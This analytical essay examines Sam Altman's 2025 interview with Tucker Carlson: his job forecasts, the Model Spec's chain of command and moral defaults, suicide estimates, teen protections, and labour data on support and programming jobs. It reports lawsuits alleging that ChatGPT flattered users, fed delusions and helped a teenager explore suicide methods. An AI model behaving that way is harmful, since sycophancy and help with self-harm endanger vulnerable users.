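# Sam Altman's September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson: ChatGPT's morals, jobs and superintelligence

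## The interview and what Altman said in it

Sam Altman is the co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Tucker Carlson, a former Fox News host, interviews guests on *The Tucker Carlson Show*. On 10 September 2025, Carlson published a conversation with Altman titled "Sam Altman on God, Elon Musk and the Mysterious Death of His Former Employee". It ran for nearly an hour, according to Newsio's *Why is Sam Altman losing sleep?* (2025), and covered religion, suicide, military use, privacy, copyright, Altman's quarrel with Elon Musk, jobs and faked recordings.

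When Carlson interviewed Altman in September 2025, ChatGPT was almost three years old, having launched in November 2022 (Lee, 2025, *The Many Problems Keeping Sam Altman Awake at Night*). OpenAI's newest model was GPT-5. Altman told Carlson that hundreds of millions of people talked to ChatGPT every day. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, had sued OpenAI. According to Newsio, they alleged that ChatGPT had helped their son explore methods of suicide.

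Gizmodo's *Tucker Carlson and Sam Altman Get Dark* noted that Carlson often describes the people building AI as godless and bent on making a god of their own, and called it "a bit baffling" that Altman agreed to appear. Most of the questions were about who decides what ChatGPT treats as right and wrong. The job forecasts came up in only a few answers, late in the conversation.

The Singju Post and Scraps from the Loft's *The Altman-Carlson Interview* each carry a full transcript. Both contain errors, and in one place they contradict each other on whether Altman said he was starting with an easy example. Their versions of the forecasts differ only in filler and stray words.

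### Some terms

OpenAI builds ChatGPT in stages. It first trains a language model, called a base model, to continue text from an enormous body of human writing. A base model can write a sermon or a scam, because it has learned from both and OpenAI has not yet trained it to refuse scams. OpenAI then trains it to answer some requests and decline others, and publishes the intended behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. Altman recalled a colleague describing the early stage as training on "the collective of all of humanity", the bad along with the good.

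A task is one piece of work, such as answering a question about a bill. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person holds, and it can survive the automation of several of them. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman had made this distinction two years before the interview, telling an audience in India that the systems of the day were very good at tasks but not at all good at whole jobs. He thought a programmer would come to manage something like a team of extremely junior developers, each able to do one minute's work at a time. Job turnover is the share of jobs that disappear or change substantially over some period. A single turnover figure can obscure which of these the speaker has in mind, though they have very different consequences for the person holding the job.

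Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, though people set the threshold differently. The word does not appear in either transcript. Carlson asked about AI that is smarter than any person, and Altman answered in those terms. Altman discusses superintelligence by name elsewhere. The programme notes for an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, list a question about it that Altman had asked the Dalai Lama.

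### The job forecasts

Carlson asked who would lose their jobs. Altman first said that no one can predict the future and that he would say "a lot of dumb things" if he tried to be precise. He then sorted occupations by how confident he was in his prediction for each. The table lists these answers and his broader predictions from elsewhere in the interview.

| Subject | What Altman expected | How sure he said he was | Date or number given |
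|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support by phone or computer | Many current workers lose their jobs and AI does the work better, except where customers want to know they have the right person | "Confident" | None |
| Nurses | Not much effect, because patients want a human connection | "Confident" | None |
| Computer programmers | No forecast of whether there will be more jobs or fewer | "Uncertain" | Five or ten years ahead |
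| Job turnover as a whole | A burst of change in a short period, but a long-run total close to the historical rate | A "controversial take", using a figure he did not vouch for | 50% of jobs every 75 years |
| Revolution and war, as in the industrial age | A richer world can absorb faster change | "Not confident"; an "instinct" | None |
| AI smarter than any person | It feels like a "really smart computer" that advises, and people go on deciding | "I don't think" it will feel otherwise | None |
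| Concentration of power | Power spreads widely among users | It "looks like" this now, and could shift | "Billions" of users |

Altman was confident that customer support jobs would decline, with "a lot of" current support going to AI, and that AI would do the work better. He gave no share, headcount or date, so his words would fit either a modest decline over twenty years or a collapse within three. He also made an exception for support where "you really want to know it's the right person", without estimating how much of the industry that is.

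Altman's forecast about nursing is based on what patients want. He said that people would still want a person when they need nursing, however good the AI's advice or the robot might be. Better technology would therefore not count against the forecast, but a change in what patients prefer or what hospitals are willing to pay for might. He also said only that nurses would not be "that impacted", so the forecast could hold even if nurses handed over many tasks, such as paperwork.

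Altman was confident that AI tools had already made programmers hugely more productive. He said they were earning more than ever because the world had wanted far more software than it had the capacity to write. This is the standard reason why automating tasks need not destroy jobs: if the work gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that employment holds up or grows. But demand can run out, or the tools can become able to work without a programmer. Altman would not predict what would happen to programmers' jobs in five or ten years.

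### A burst of change and an ordinary total

Carlson then asked how big the displacement would be. Altman said someone, whom he did not name, had recently told him that about half of all jobs change significantly every 75 years on average, though they don't necessarily go away. Later in the same answer he said "I have no idea if this is true or not" but kept the number for the sake of argument.

Altman predicted that AI would bring a moment of "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change. A lot of the job turnover would come in one such burst. Over the long run, the total would not be "dramatically different than the historical rate", and there would "somehow" be less turnover than people think.

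Altman predicted both the burst and the long-run total, but a listener could easily come away with only one of them, and so be either alarmed or almost indifferent. He did not say how long the burst would last or how much of the change would happen during it, and a worker would need to know both to judge how much to worry.

Altman also shifted from one claim to another. The statistic he had heard was about jobs that "significantly change", but he went on to describe a world 75 years from now in which half of all people are "doing something totally new". A nurse who starts writing notes with an AI has a job that has changed, while a support agent who retrains as an electrician is doing something totally new. If the 50% refers to cases like the nurse's, it is hardly an estimate of displacement, which is what Carlson had asked about.

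Carlson pointed out that the last industrial revolution had come with revolution and world wars. Altman said he was not confident, but his instinct was that a much richer world could absorb more change faster. He conceded that jobs are not only about money, and that society was already in "a pretty bad place" on meaning, belonging and community. He cited the Covid pandemic as evidence of resilience, because life changed from one week to the next and people adapted better than he had feared. He did not think AI would be "nearly that abrupt", which still allows for very fast change, and he was no more specific about its speed.

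### AI smarter than any person

Carlson argued that AI is probably already smarter than any person, and that if people come to agree it also makes better decisions, it displaces them from the centre of the world. Altman replied that it would instead feel like a "really smart computer" whose advice people sometimes take and sometimes ignore, and that it would not diminish their sense of agency. He said many users would already call ChatGPT much smarter than themselves at almost everything, yet they still choose what to ask and what to listen to.

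Carlson asked whether people would be displaced, but Altman talked about how it would feel. Someone who follows the computer's advice nearly every time, because it is nearly always right, may feel entirely in charge even if the computer has displaced them. Altman's answer also assumes AI of the kind he described at the start of the interview, which does nothing unless somebody asks and has no sense of agency or autonomy. If AI stays like that, his picture of it as an adviser is natural, but the picture applies much less to systems that act for long stretches without being asked.

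When Carlson asked about downsides, Altman mentioned the risk that models could help design biological weapons, but said that he worries most about "unknown unknowns". As an example, he said that people had begun to pick up ChatGPT's rhythm and its heavy use of em dashes. He called the example silly, and the harm is trivial. But it counts slightly against the view that people simply take or leave what the machine offers, because nobody had decided to write like a chatbot.

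Carlson suggested that the technology would give Altman more power than any living person. Altman said he used to worry a lot about AI concentrating power in a few people or companies, but now expected a broad "up leveling" in which everybody becomes more capable, or at least "everybody that embraces the technology". He cited the number of people already using chatbots to get more done and start businesses, and said twice that this could change. Widespread use does not necessarily give users control over the technology, however. When Carlson asked who makes the moral decisions about ChatGPT's behaviour, Altman said that he was the person to hold accountable, since he or the board could overrule those decisions.

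### How the press reported it

Much of the attention went to an exchange about Suchir Balaji, a 26-year-old former OpenAI researcher who had publicly accused the company of violating copyright and who died in November 2024. Carlson asserted that Balaji was murdered. Altman said he believed it was suicide, and asked for more respect for Balaji's memory and family. San Francisco's police and medical examiner had closed the case in February 2025 with a finding of suicide, which Balaji's parents dispute (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025, *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji's death a suicide*). Musk repeated the murder claim within hours of the broadcast (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2025, *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory*). Pirate Wires (2025) judged that the exchange about Balaji, which lasted about five minutes, was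 a large part of why the interview went viral.

The reports on jobs mostly quoted Altman's line about customer support correctly, but they were less accurate about programmers. Altman had said how confident he was about each occupation, not which would be affected first. Roche (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs*, nevertheless wrote that support would go first and that Altman suggested programmers "could be next". NDTV's *AI To Replace Customer Service Jobs First* opened by naming programming and customer service together as the first jobs to go. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts AI will cause major job losses in these fields* listed programmers among the most affected. Business Insider's article, which survives in Nenni's forum copy, *Sam Altman predicts AI will take customer service jobs first*, says in its summary points that programmers are possibly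 "next", and only further down quotes Altman saying he is uncertain whether there will be more programming jobs or fewer.

Several accounts of Altman's claim about job turnover left out its reassuring part, that the long-run total would be ordinary. Roche and TechRadar reported the acceleration without it. So did Husain's *Sam Altman on AI and jobs*, which was otherwise fairer than most and kept Altman's doubts about programming. The Business Insider piece quoted both parts, but its summary described AI as compressing "centuries" of turnover into "just a few years", and Altman had given neither span. Altman said that "someone" had told him the figure of 50% in 75 years, but TechRadar attributed it to research and Husain presented it as historical fact.

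A few phrases attributed to Altman seem to have no source. NDTV closes with a quotation from Altman about finding where AI can "add the most value", and Storyboard18's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman on which jobs AI will replace* says he called the loss of support jobs the "most concerning" shift. Neither phrase is in either transcript. NDTV also credits Altman with saying that vulnerable customers need human reassurance. He did not make that point, and in Roche's article it is the journalist's own objection to him.

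Roche also gathered sceptical replies from the contact-centre industry. Steve Blood of the software company Five9 noted that there are plenty of books on how to run companies and asked whether that meant the world no longer needed chief executives. Tod Famous of Crescendo predicted that more people would work in customer service in three years than in 2025. The research firm Cavell expected demand for agents to rise from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million by 2029. Five9 and Crescendo both sell support automation, so their doubts are more interesting than a trade union's would be, although vendors also have reasons not to alarm the managers who buy from them.

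TechRadar also wrongly reported in its summary that AI's effects on the workforce were keeping Altman awake. Roytburg (2025), in *'I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched'*, was closer to the transcripts. Altman said he lost the most sleep over very small decisions about how the model behaves, because hundreds of millions of people talk to it. When Carlson pressed him for specifics, he spoke of the people who talk to ChatGPT and then take their own lives.

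## How ChatGPT's moral rules are set, and what happened to them

When Altman described a base model learning from all of humanity's writing, Carlson objected that the Marquis de Sade has nothing in common with the Gospel of John. Training a model only to continue both texts gives it no basis for favoring either. Altman said this basis comes later, when OpenAI trains the model to follow the Model Spec. The spec sets absolute limits, along with defaults that users can change.

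### What is in the Model Spec

OpenAI published the first draft in May 2024 with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The version in force during the interview, dated 11 April (OpenAI, 2025), gave every instruction a level of authority. When two instructions conflicted, the model was supposed to follow the higher one. Platform rules ranked highest, and neither users nor developers building products on OpenAI's models could change them. Most were prohibitions, such as the one against helping to cause physical harm. Developers' instructions came next, then users' instructions, then guidelines, which context alone could override. For example, a user who asked ChatGPT to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrode the guideline against swearing.

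By default, if a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance", but if asked whether slavery should be legal, it should clearly answer that slavery is wrong. Developers and users can override this default on moral questions. In one example in the spec, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model then argues that side to a user who may not know about the instruction. OpenAI (2025) kept the rule in the 27 October version, but added that outside developers must not use customisation to bias ChatGPT itself in ways that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

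The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, called this structure a deontological chain of command: the model should obey rules according to their rank, and should not work out for itself which action would do the most good. OpenAI intends this. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if the company trained models to obey only instructions that fit its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a fair reason to stop a model from overruling people, but OpenAI still made a moral judgement when it decided that the model should take a position on slavery and not on euthanasia.

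OpenAI revised the document two days after the interview and has kept revising it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list these changes up to August 2026:

| Date of revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | A new top level, called root, above OpenAI's own system messages; rules for AI agents that act in the world; edits prompted by public feedback |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania as well as self-harm; a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant |
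| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clearer guidance on how the assistant should relate to teenagers, on false premises, and on models' limits |

Altman said that he or the board could overrule a decision, and the September change affects how they could do that. System messages, which are instructions that OpenAI adds to a conversation, often out of the user's sight, previously had the same authority as the top rules. Since the change, they cannot override a root rule. Altman could still have a root rule changed, but formally OpenAI would have to change the spec or its detailed policies.

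### Whom OpenAI consulted

Carlson asked who had made these choices. Altman mentioned a "model behavior team" but would not name its members. OpenAI's 2026 account describes an open internal process in which any employee can propose a change, dozens of people have written text, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the result. Neither Altman nor the board appears in that account. This doesn't contradict Altman, since a chief executive can overrule a committee without sitting on it, but outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

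Altman also said that OpenAI had consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers", then immediately widened the group to include people who had thought about the ethics of technology. The 2026 account lists staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications, along with public feedback, but mentions no philosophers. *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI's report on a public survey, came out two weeks before the interview and doesn't mention them either, referring only to "expert input". The consultation may well have happened, but it is odd that OpenAI left it out of two long explanations of where the rules come from.

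The survey is much better documented. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, all able to read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four possible answers to each one. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers using the spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. They differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

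That 80% is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds. If the figure counts pairs of answers ranked in the same order, two random rankings would agree on 50% of them on average. OpenAI also acknowledged that the ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, which could bring its rankings closer to the public's whatever the spec contained. The participants never read the spec itself, and OpenAI did not go back to ask them about the changes it drew from their answers. It also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the chain of command, so the public had the least influence over the rules that bind users most tightly.

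### The weighted average

Carlson said that if Altman makes the decisions, the assumptions he grew up with will spread to billions of people. Altman replied that he does not impose his own views, and that ChatGPT allows plenty of things he disagrees with. He thought ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average or whatever of humanity's moral view", based on its users for now and eventually on everyone.

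Such an average is hard to define. Suppose that 60% of people think eating meat is acceptable and 40% think it is wrong. Under majority rule, ChatGPT's answer to everybody would be that eating meat is acceptable, including to the 40% who disagree. Another method is to score "acceptable" as 1 and "wrong" as 0 and take the mean, which is 0.6. In words, that might become "eating meat is slightly wrong", a view that nobody in the example holds. ChatGPT could also adapt to each user, helping the meat-eater cook a roast and the vegetarian write an essay against eating meat, without telling either that they are mistaken.

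If ChatGPT adapts to each user, it isn't averaging anything, because it would behave the same way whether the split was 60 to 40 or 90 to 10.

Carlson tested the idea by asking whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that was as opposed to gay marriage as most Africans are. Under majority rule, the answer would depend on whose views were counted, since most ChatGPT users might disagree with most of humanity. Altman instead said that individual users should be allowed to have a problem with gay people, and that the AI shouldn't tell them they are "wrong or immoral or dumb", though it might suggest another way to think about it. Adapting to each user like this is probably the only workable policy for a company with customers almost everywhere, but it abandons the average he had just proposed. It also leaves open what ChatGPT should say to a user who asks about gay marriage without stating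 a view.

The spec does cover that user, and its solution differs from all three. Everyone gets the same overview of the main positions, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". In the meat example, the majority view might get somewhat more space, but ChatGPT would not declare either side right. This is the closest the spec comes to a weighted average, and it applies only to how much space each view gets. Popularity does not affect the answer about slavery. Under the spec, ChatGPT also should not change its stance solely to agree with a user.

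OpenAI's survey could not have supplied the average either, because it concentrated on preferences that participants shared. It left their disagreements, where a weighted average would make a difference, for future research.

### Carlson's demand for a creed

Near the end of the interview, Carlson called the technology a religion, meaning something people assume is more powerful than they are and look to for guidance. He said religions have a catechism, so anyone can find out what they are for and against. In his view, ChatGPT also has moral positions, but because nobody states them openly, it may guide people "in a kind of stealthy way" to conclusions they don't notice themselves reaching. He asked why OpenAI did not declare its positions, for instance that it supports suicide for the terminally ill but not for children.

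Altman replied that this was why OpenAI wrote the Model Spec. Before it existed, people who disliked an answer could not tell whether it was a bug or what OpenAI intended. He expected the document to become very long and complicated, because ChatGPT will not work the same way for every user in every country.

I would concede most of this point to Altman if not for limits that OpenAI itself describes. The public version may leave out details. In the April version, OpenAI also instructs the model to keep some things confidential, including the company's non-public policies. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the spec, which it tries to write up to three months ahead of their actual behaviour. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about what OpenAI intends, but less about what ChatGPT will do. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests to measure the gap between the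 spec and its models' behaviour.

Much of the creed is about when not to take sides, which Carlson might also find disappointing. But neutrality is a moral position too, and OpenAI admits that its version "may be controversial" because the model may stay neutral on things some people consider wrong. The creed is at least public, so people can object to it.

### Suicide and the 1,500 people a week

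Carlson brought up the lawsuit over a suicide that ChatGPT had allegedly facilitated, and asked whether ChatGPT's official position was that suicide is bad. Altman said "of course". Carlson then asked about countries where assisted dying is legal. Altman, who stressed that he was thinking on the spot, said that ChatGPT might tell a terminally ill patient in such a country that the option exists, without advocating it. He eventually said that ChatGPT should not be "for or against things", which is hard to reconcile with having an official position. Carlson argued that once a society accepts assisted dying, it ends up helping people to die because they are poor or depressed. Altman called opposition to all such killing a coherent position and said he wanted more time to think.

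Under the April spec, the model should respond to a person in crisis with empathy, offer crisis resources where appropriate, and never change the subject or quit the conversation. Altman confirmed that ChatGPT repeatedly directs these users to a suicide hotline but that OpenAI does not call the authorities.

He then estimated how many people this fails. He said that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, which would mean that about 1,500 of those who die each week had used it. He added that they had probably discussed suicide with it, and that "we probably didn't save their lives".

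The estimate of 1,500 assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. They may not, because they probably differ from the world's population in age, country and income. Even if the rate is the same, the 1,500 are people who use ChatGPT, and Altman had no figure for how many of them had mentioned suicide to it. The estimate also doesn't measure harm, because it would be the same whether ChatGPT influenced nobody or made some people safer and others less safe.

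In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, which is Altman's 10% of the world, that is 1.2 million people, or 800 times his estimate of weekly suicides among users. The two numbers are compatible, because most people who express such intent do not die that week. But the larger number is more useful for deciding how ChatGPT should respond, because those are the people it has a chance to help.

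### Teenagers, parents and the authorities

In the interview, Altman said it would be "very reasonable" for OpenAI to call the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company cannot reach the parents, but that this was not yet policy. Six days later, Altman (2025) announced such a policy in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. OpenAI would try to contact the parents of an under-18 user with suicidal thoughts and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities "in case of imminent harm".

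The policy requires OpenAI to know who is under 18. Altman announced a system that would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and treat them as minors if their age was in doubt. In some cases or countries, OpenAI might ask for identification. He admitted that this would reduce adults' privacy but thought the tradeoff was worthwhile.

He had also told Carlson that OpenAI might take some freedom away from "users that we think are in fragile mental places", including adults, by refusing certain questions even when the user says they are for fiction or research. The September post applied the stricter rule on fiction only to teenagers, so adults could still get help with a story that depicts a suicide. Fragile adults are therefore less protected than Altman's remarks suggested, though they are also much harder to identify than teenagers.

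At the end of September OpenAI previewed controls that would let parents link their accounts to their teenagers'. *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (Vaishnavi J, 2025) counts this as the company's third post on teen safety in two weeks. The system would also notify parents when it detected acute distress, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces measures to protect teens using ChatGPT*. On 3 October OpenAI updated its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, to recognise distress better, and reported that it now handled such conversations as well as the slower reasoning model. Under the December principles, the model should refuse roleplay involving self-harm with teenagers, refuse to help them conceal harm, and encourage them to involve trusted adults.

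In November 2025 two American legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California state courts for users and bereaved families. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was too eager to flatter and agree, and that ChatGPT drove some users to delusions or suicide. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that it was reviewing the filings and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. The suits concern what ChatGPT did, so a well-written spec is only a partial defence. It could even help the plaintiffs, who could compare the conversations with the standard it sets.

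### Privilege and military use

When Carlson raised totalitarian control, Altman said the AI policy he most wanted to pass was "AI privilege". Conversations with an AI about health or legal problems would get the same protection from the government as conversations with a doctor or lawyer. He repeated the proposal in the September post, with exceptions under which threats to life might go to human reviewers. Courts have not provided this protection under existing law. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude, the chatbot made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Because a chatbot is not a lawyer, legislators would probably have to create the privilege Altman wants.

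Altman said that OpenAI would not build "killer attack drones". He supposed that many people in the military asked ChatGPT for advice, and said he did not know exactly how to feel about that. He compared himself to a maker of kitchen knives, who knows that a few will be used to kill, rather than to a maker of rifles. The comparison became harder to sustain in February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. This is consistent with Altman's answer about drones, but Carlson had asked whether the technology would be part of a decision to kill. A ban on directing autonomous weapons does not prevent the models from advising a human who makes that decision.

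## What employment evidence shows about the job forecasts

Altman's most confident job forecast was that AI would do customer support better and that many current support workers would lose their jobs. Neither claim implies the other, since a company might replace its agents with a worse chatbot because it is cheap, or give them a very good AI and keep them all.

### Does AI do support work better?

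The best-known evidence comes from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied a company that gave its support agents an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents with and without it over the same period. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a research review, reports that the study covered 5,179 agents, that newer and less skilled agents gained most while the best gained little, and that staff turnover fell.

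At that speed, the same queue of problems takes 13% fewer hours. We can't tell from the productivity figure alone whether the company would employ 13% fewer agents or keep them all and take on more customers.

A later experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba had less favorable results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI assistance shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but that customers were no less likely to come back within three days. The AI therefore does not seem to have solved more of their problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents.

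Both experiments compare people who have AI with people who don't, whereas Altman was talking about AI doing the work in place of a person. The first also began before ChatGPT existed, so it is a poor guide to what a 2026 model could do alone. Altman may well be right that AI will do the work better, but these experiments can't show whether he is.

### What companies have done

Shortly before the interview, Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said that AI had let him cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. This is the clearest large example in favour of Altman's forecast, but Salesforce sells AI support agents, so Benioff's claim also promotes its products. The company also said it had moved hundreds of the staff to other departments, so the cut of about 4,000 support jobs did not put 4,000 people out of work.

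Two other companies partly or wholly reversed course. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive conceded that cutting costs had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, then cancelled the cuts in August and apologised. The staff's union said calls had been increasing.

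All of this happened before Altman spoke to Carlson. The reversals show that managers can overestimate a chatbot, but they involved chatbots from 2024 and 2025, and managers who use better ones may not have the same regrets.

The LessWrong post *Where will call center workers go* also describes companies that dismissed call-centre workers and soon rehired them, and concludes that the technology was not ready. It expects this to change, because a human charges $2 to $10 a call and an AI agent will cost pennies. The post also argues that the number of calls to answer is fixed, which matters a great deal for the forecast. People want more software when it gets cheaper, but few want to phone their bank more often. There is probably some extra demand, since many companies hide their phone numbers because calls are expensive, but it is hard to imagine it growing as demand for software has.

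Surveys of managers are less informative than they look. In March 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to cut their support workforce significantly would abandon those plans. This was a forecast, and companies that abandon a large cut can still make a small one. The testing company eSkill's *AI is overtaking contact centers. What’s left for human agents?* cites another Gartner survey, which found that 85% of service leaders were expanding their human agents' responsibilities as AI reduced the number of contacts. This could be true of a company that made its jobs more interesting, or of one that halved its number of agents and gave each of them more to do.

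### How many support jobs have gone

Headcounts cover far more employers than a few well-known cases. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts global call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

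The decline in call-centre employment started in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. That timing alone is weak evidence that AI caused it, since companies were also moving customers to apps and websites. Revelio's comparison with other office work is more persuasive. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT's launch, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. A general slump in office work therefore cannot explain the difference. AI is the obvious possible cause, but the comparison cannot separate its effect from other changes in how companies handle customers.

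The peak came 21 months before the interview, so Altman was partly describing a decline that had already begun. That decline has been slow so far, at about 2% a year, but it could speed up. Revelio cites the chief executive of the outsourcing company TaskUs, who said AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25% to 50%.

Job growth in the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of outsourced support, seems to count against Altman's forecast. The country's industry association reported that the contact-centre and business-process segment added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasted this growth with Altman's stronger claim elsewhere that customer support would be "totally gone". The growth is fair evidence against that claim but weaker evidence against what he told Carlson,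 because jobs can grow in one country even as they decline worldwide.

AI might even help the Philippines gain customer-service jobs. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that when language is easier to trade across borders, labour is too. A company in Ohio might then replace its American agents with Filipino agents who use AI. The Philippine segment also includes business services other than customer service, and The Straits Times notes that hiring might have been stronger without automation. The industry has cut its best-case target for total outsourcing employment in 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million, although the old target would have required growth of almost 10% a year.

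The United States had 2,666,000 customer service jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*. The bureau projects that this number will fall by 141,800, or about 5%, by 2035, partly because of automation. Only cashiers and general office clerks are projected to lose more jobs, according to the bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*.

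That projection may understate the decline. A year earlier, the bureau had projected a 5.5% fall from 2,814,000 jobs in 2024 by 2034, according to Wagedex's *Customer Service Representatives*. That would leave about 2.66 million jobs, almost exactly the number the bureau then reported for 2025, so on paper the occupation lost in one year what it was projected to lose in ten. Some of the drop may come from revised data, because the two figures belong to separate rounds of projections, but it still counts against a forecast of gradual decline.

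A larger figure is less reliable. *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, a blog post by Simple AI, which sells AI phone agents, claims that more than 218,000 American jobs disappeared in a year. The figure appears to come from subtracting a 2025 count by a different organisation, CMP Research, from the bureau's 2024 figure.

These numbers support Altman on the direction of change, but they don't yet support his prediction that many current support workers would lose their jobs. Payroll data from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, show that employment of older customer service workers has held steady or grown since ChatGPT's launch, while the losses have been among young workers. A company can shrink a call centre without dismissing anyone if it stops replacing people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 289,500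 openings a year in the occupation because workers retire or change careers, around twenty times the projected annual loss of jobs. So far, the people typically affected may be those who would have been hired for support jobs but weren't.

### Programmers

Altman declined to predict whether there would be more or fewer programming jobs. The most relevant research tracks AI exposure, a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks current AI can do or speed up. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, sorted occupations into five groups by exposure and followed them in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month.

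Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the economists found no widespread job loss across the economy.

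The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose their jobs. But the study cites research on California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so reduced hiring may not fully explain the gap.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused all of this. Exposed and unexposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the Covid pandemic. Exposed occupations also employ more graduates. Without adjustment, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the economists adjusted for the share of graduates, the gap halved to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.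 But adjusting for education might remove part of AI's own effect, since a degree teaches the kind of written-down knowledge that language models have learned. The economists call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

The pattern persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations and technology firms. This is evidence against a slump in the technology industry as the cause, but it also means that the 19% figure is not specific to programmers. In the first version of the study, in August 2025, they reported separately that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak.

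The study also separates occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment fell for young workers in the first group and rose somewhat for workers over 40 in the second. This fits Altman's 2023 picture of a programmer managing a team of AI junior developers, since that programmer would have less reason to hire human ones.

Official projections are more optimistic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that computer and mathematical jobs will grow 7.3% by 2035, about twice as fast as all employment. But that group is much broader than programming and includes data science, one of the fastest-growing occupations. Overall growth also does little for new graduates if employers want people with experience. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the Census Bureau, found that graduates in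 the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors.

Altman also said that programmers were earning more than ever. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth in occupations heavily exposed to AI fell after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was concentrated among low earners, with no significant change for top earners. This is compatible with Altman's remark, but it suggests that support agents who keep their jobs may see slower wage growth.

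Altman's refusal to predict the number of programming jobs looks sensible. But how hard those jobs would be to get was also worth predicting, because an occupation can grow while becoming much harder to enter.

### Nurses

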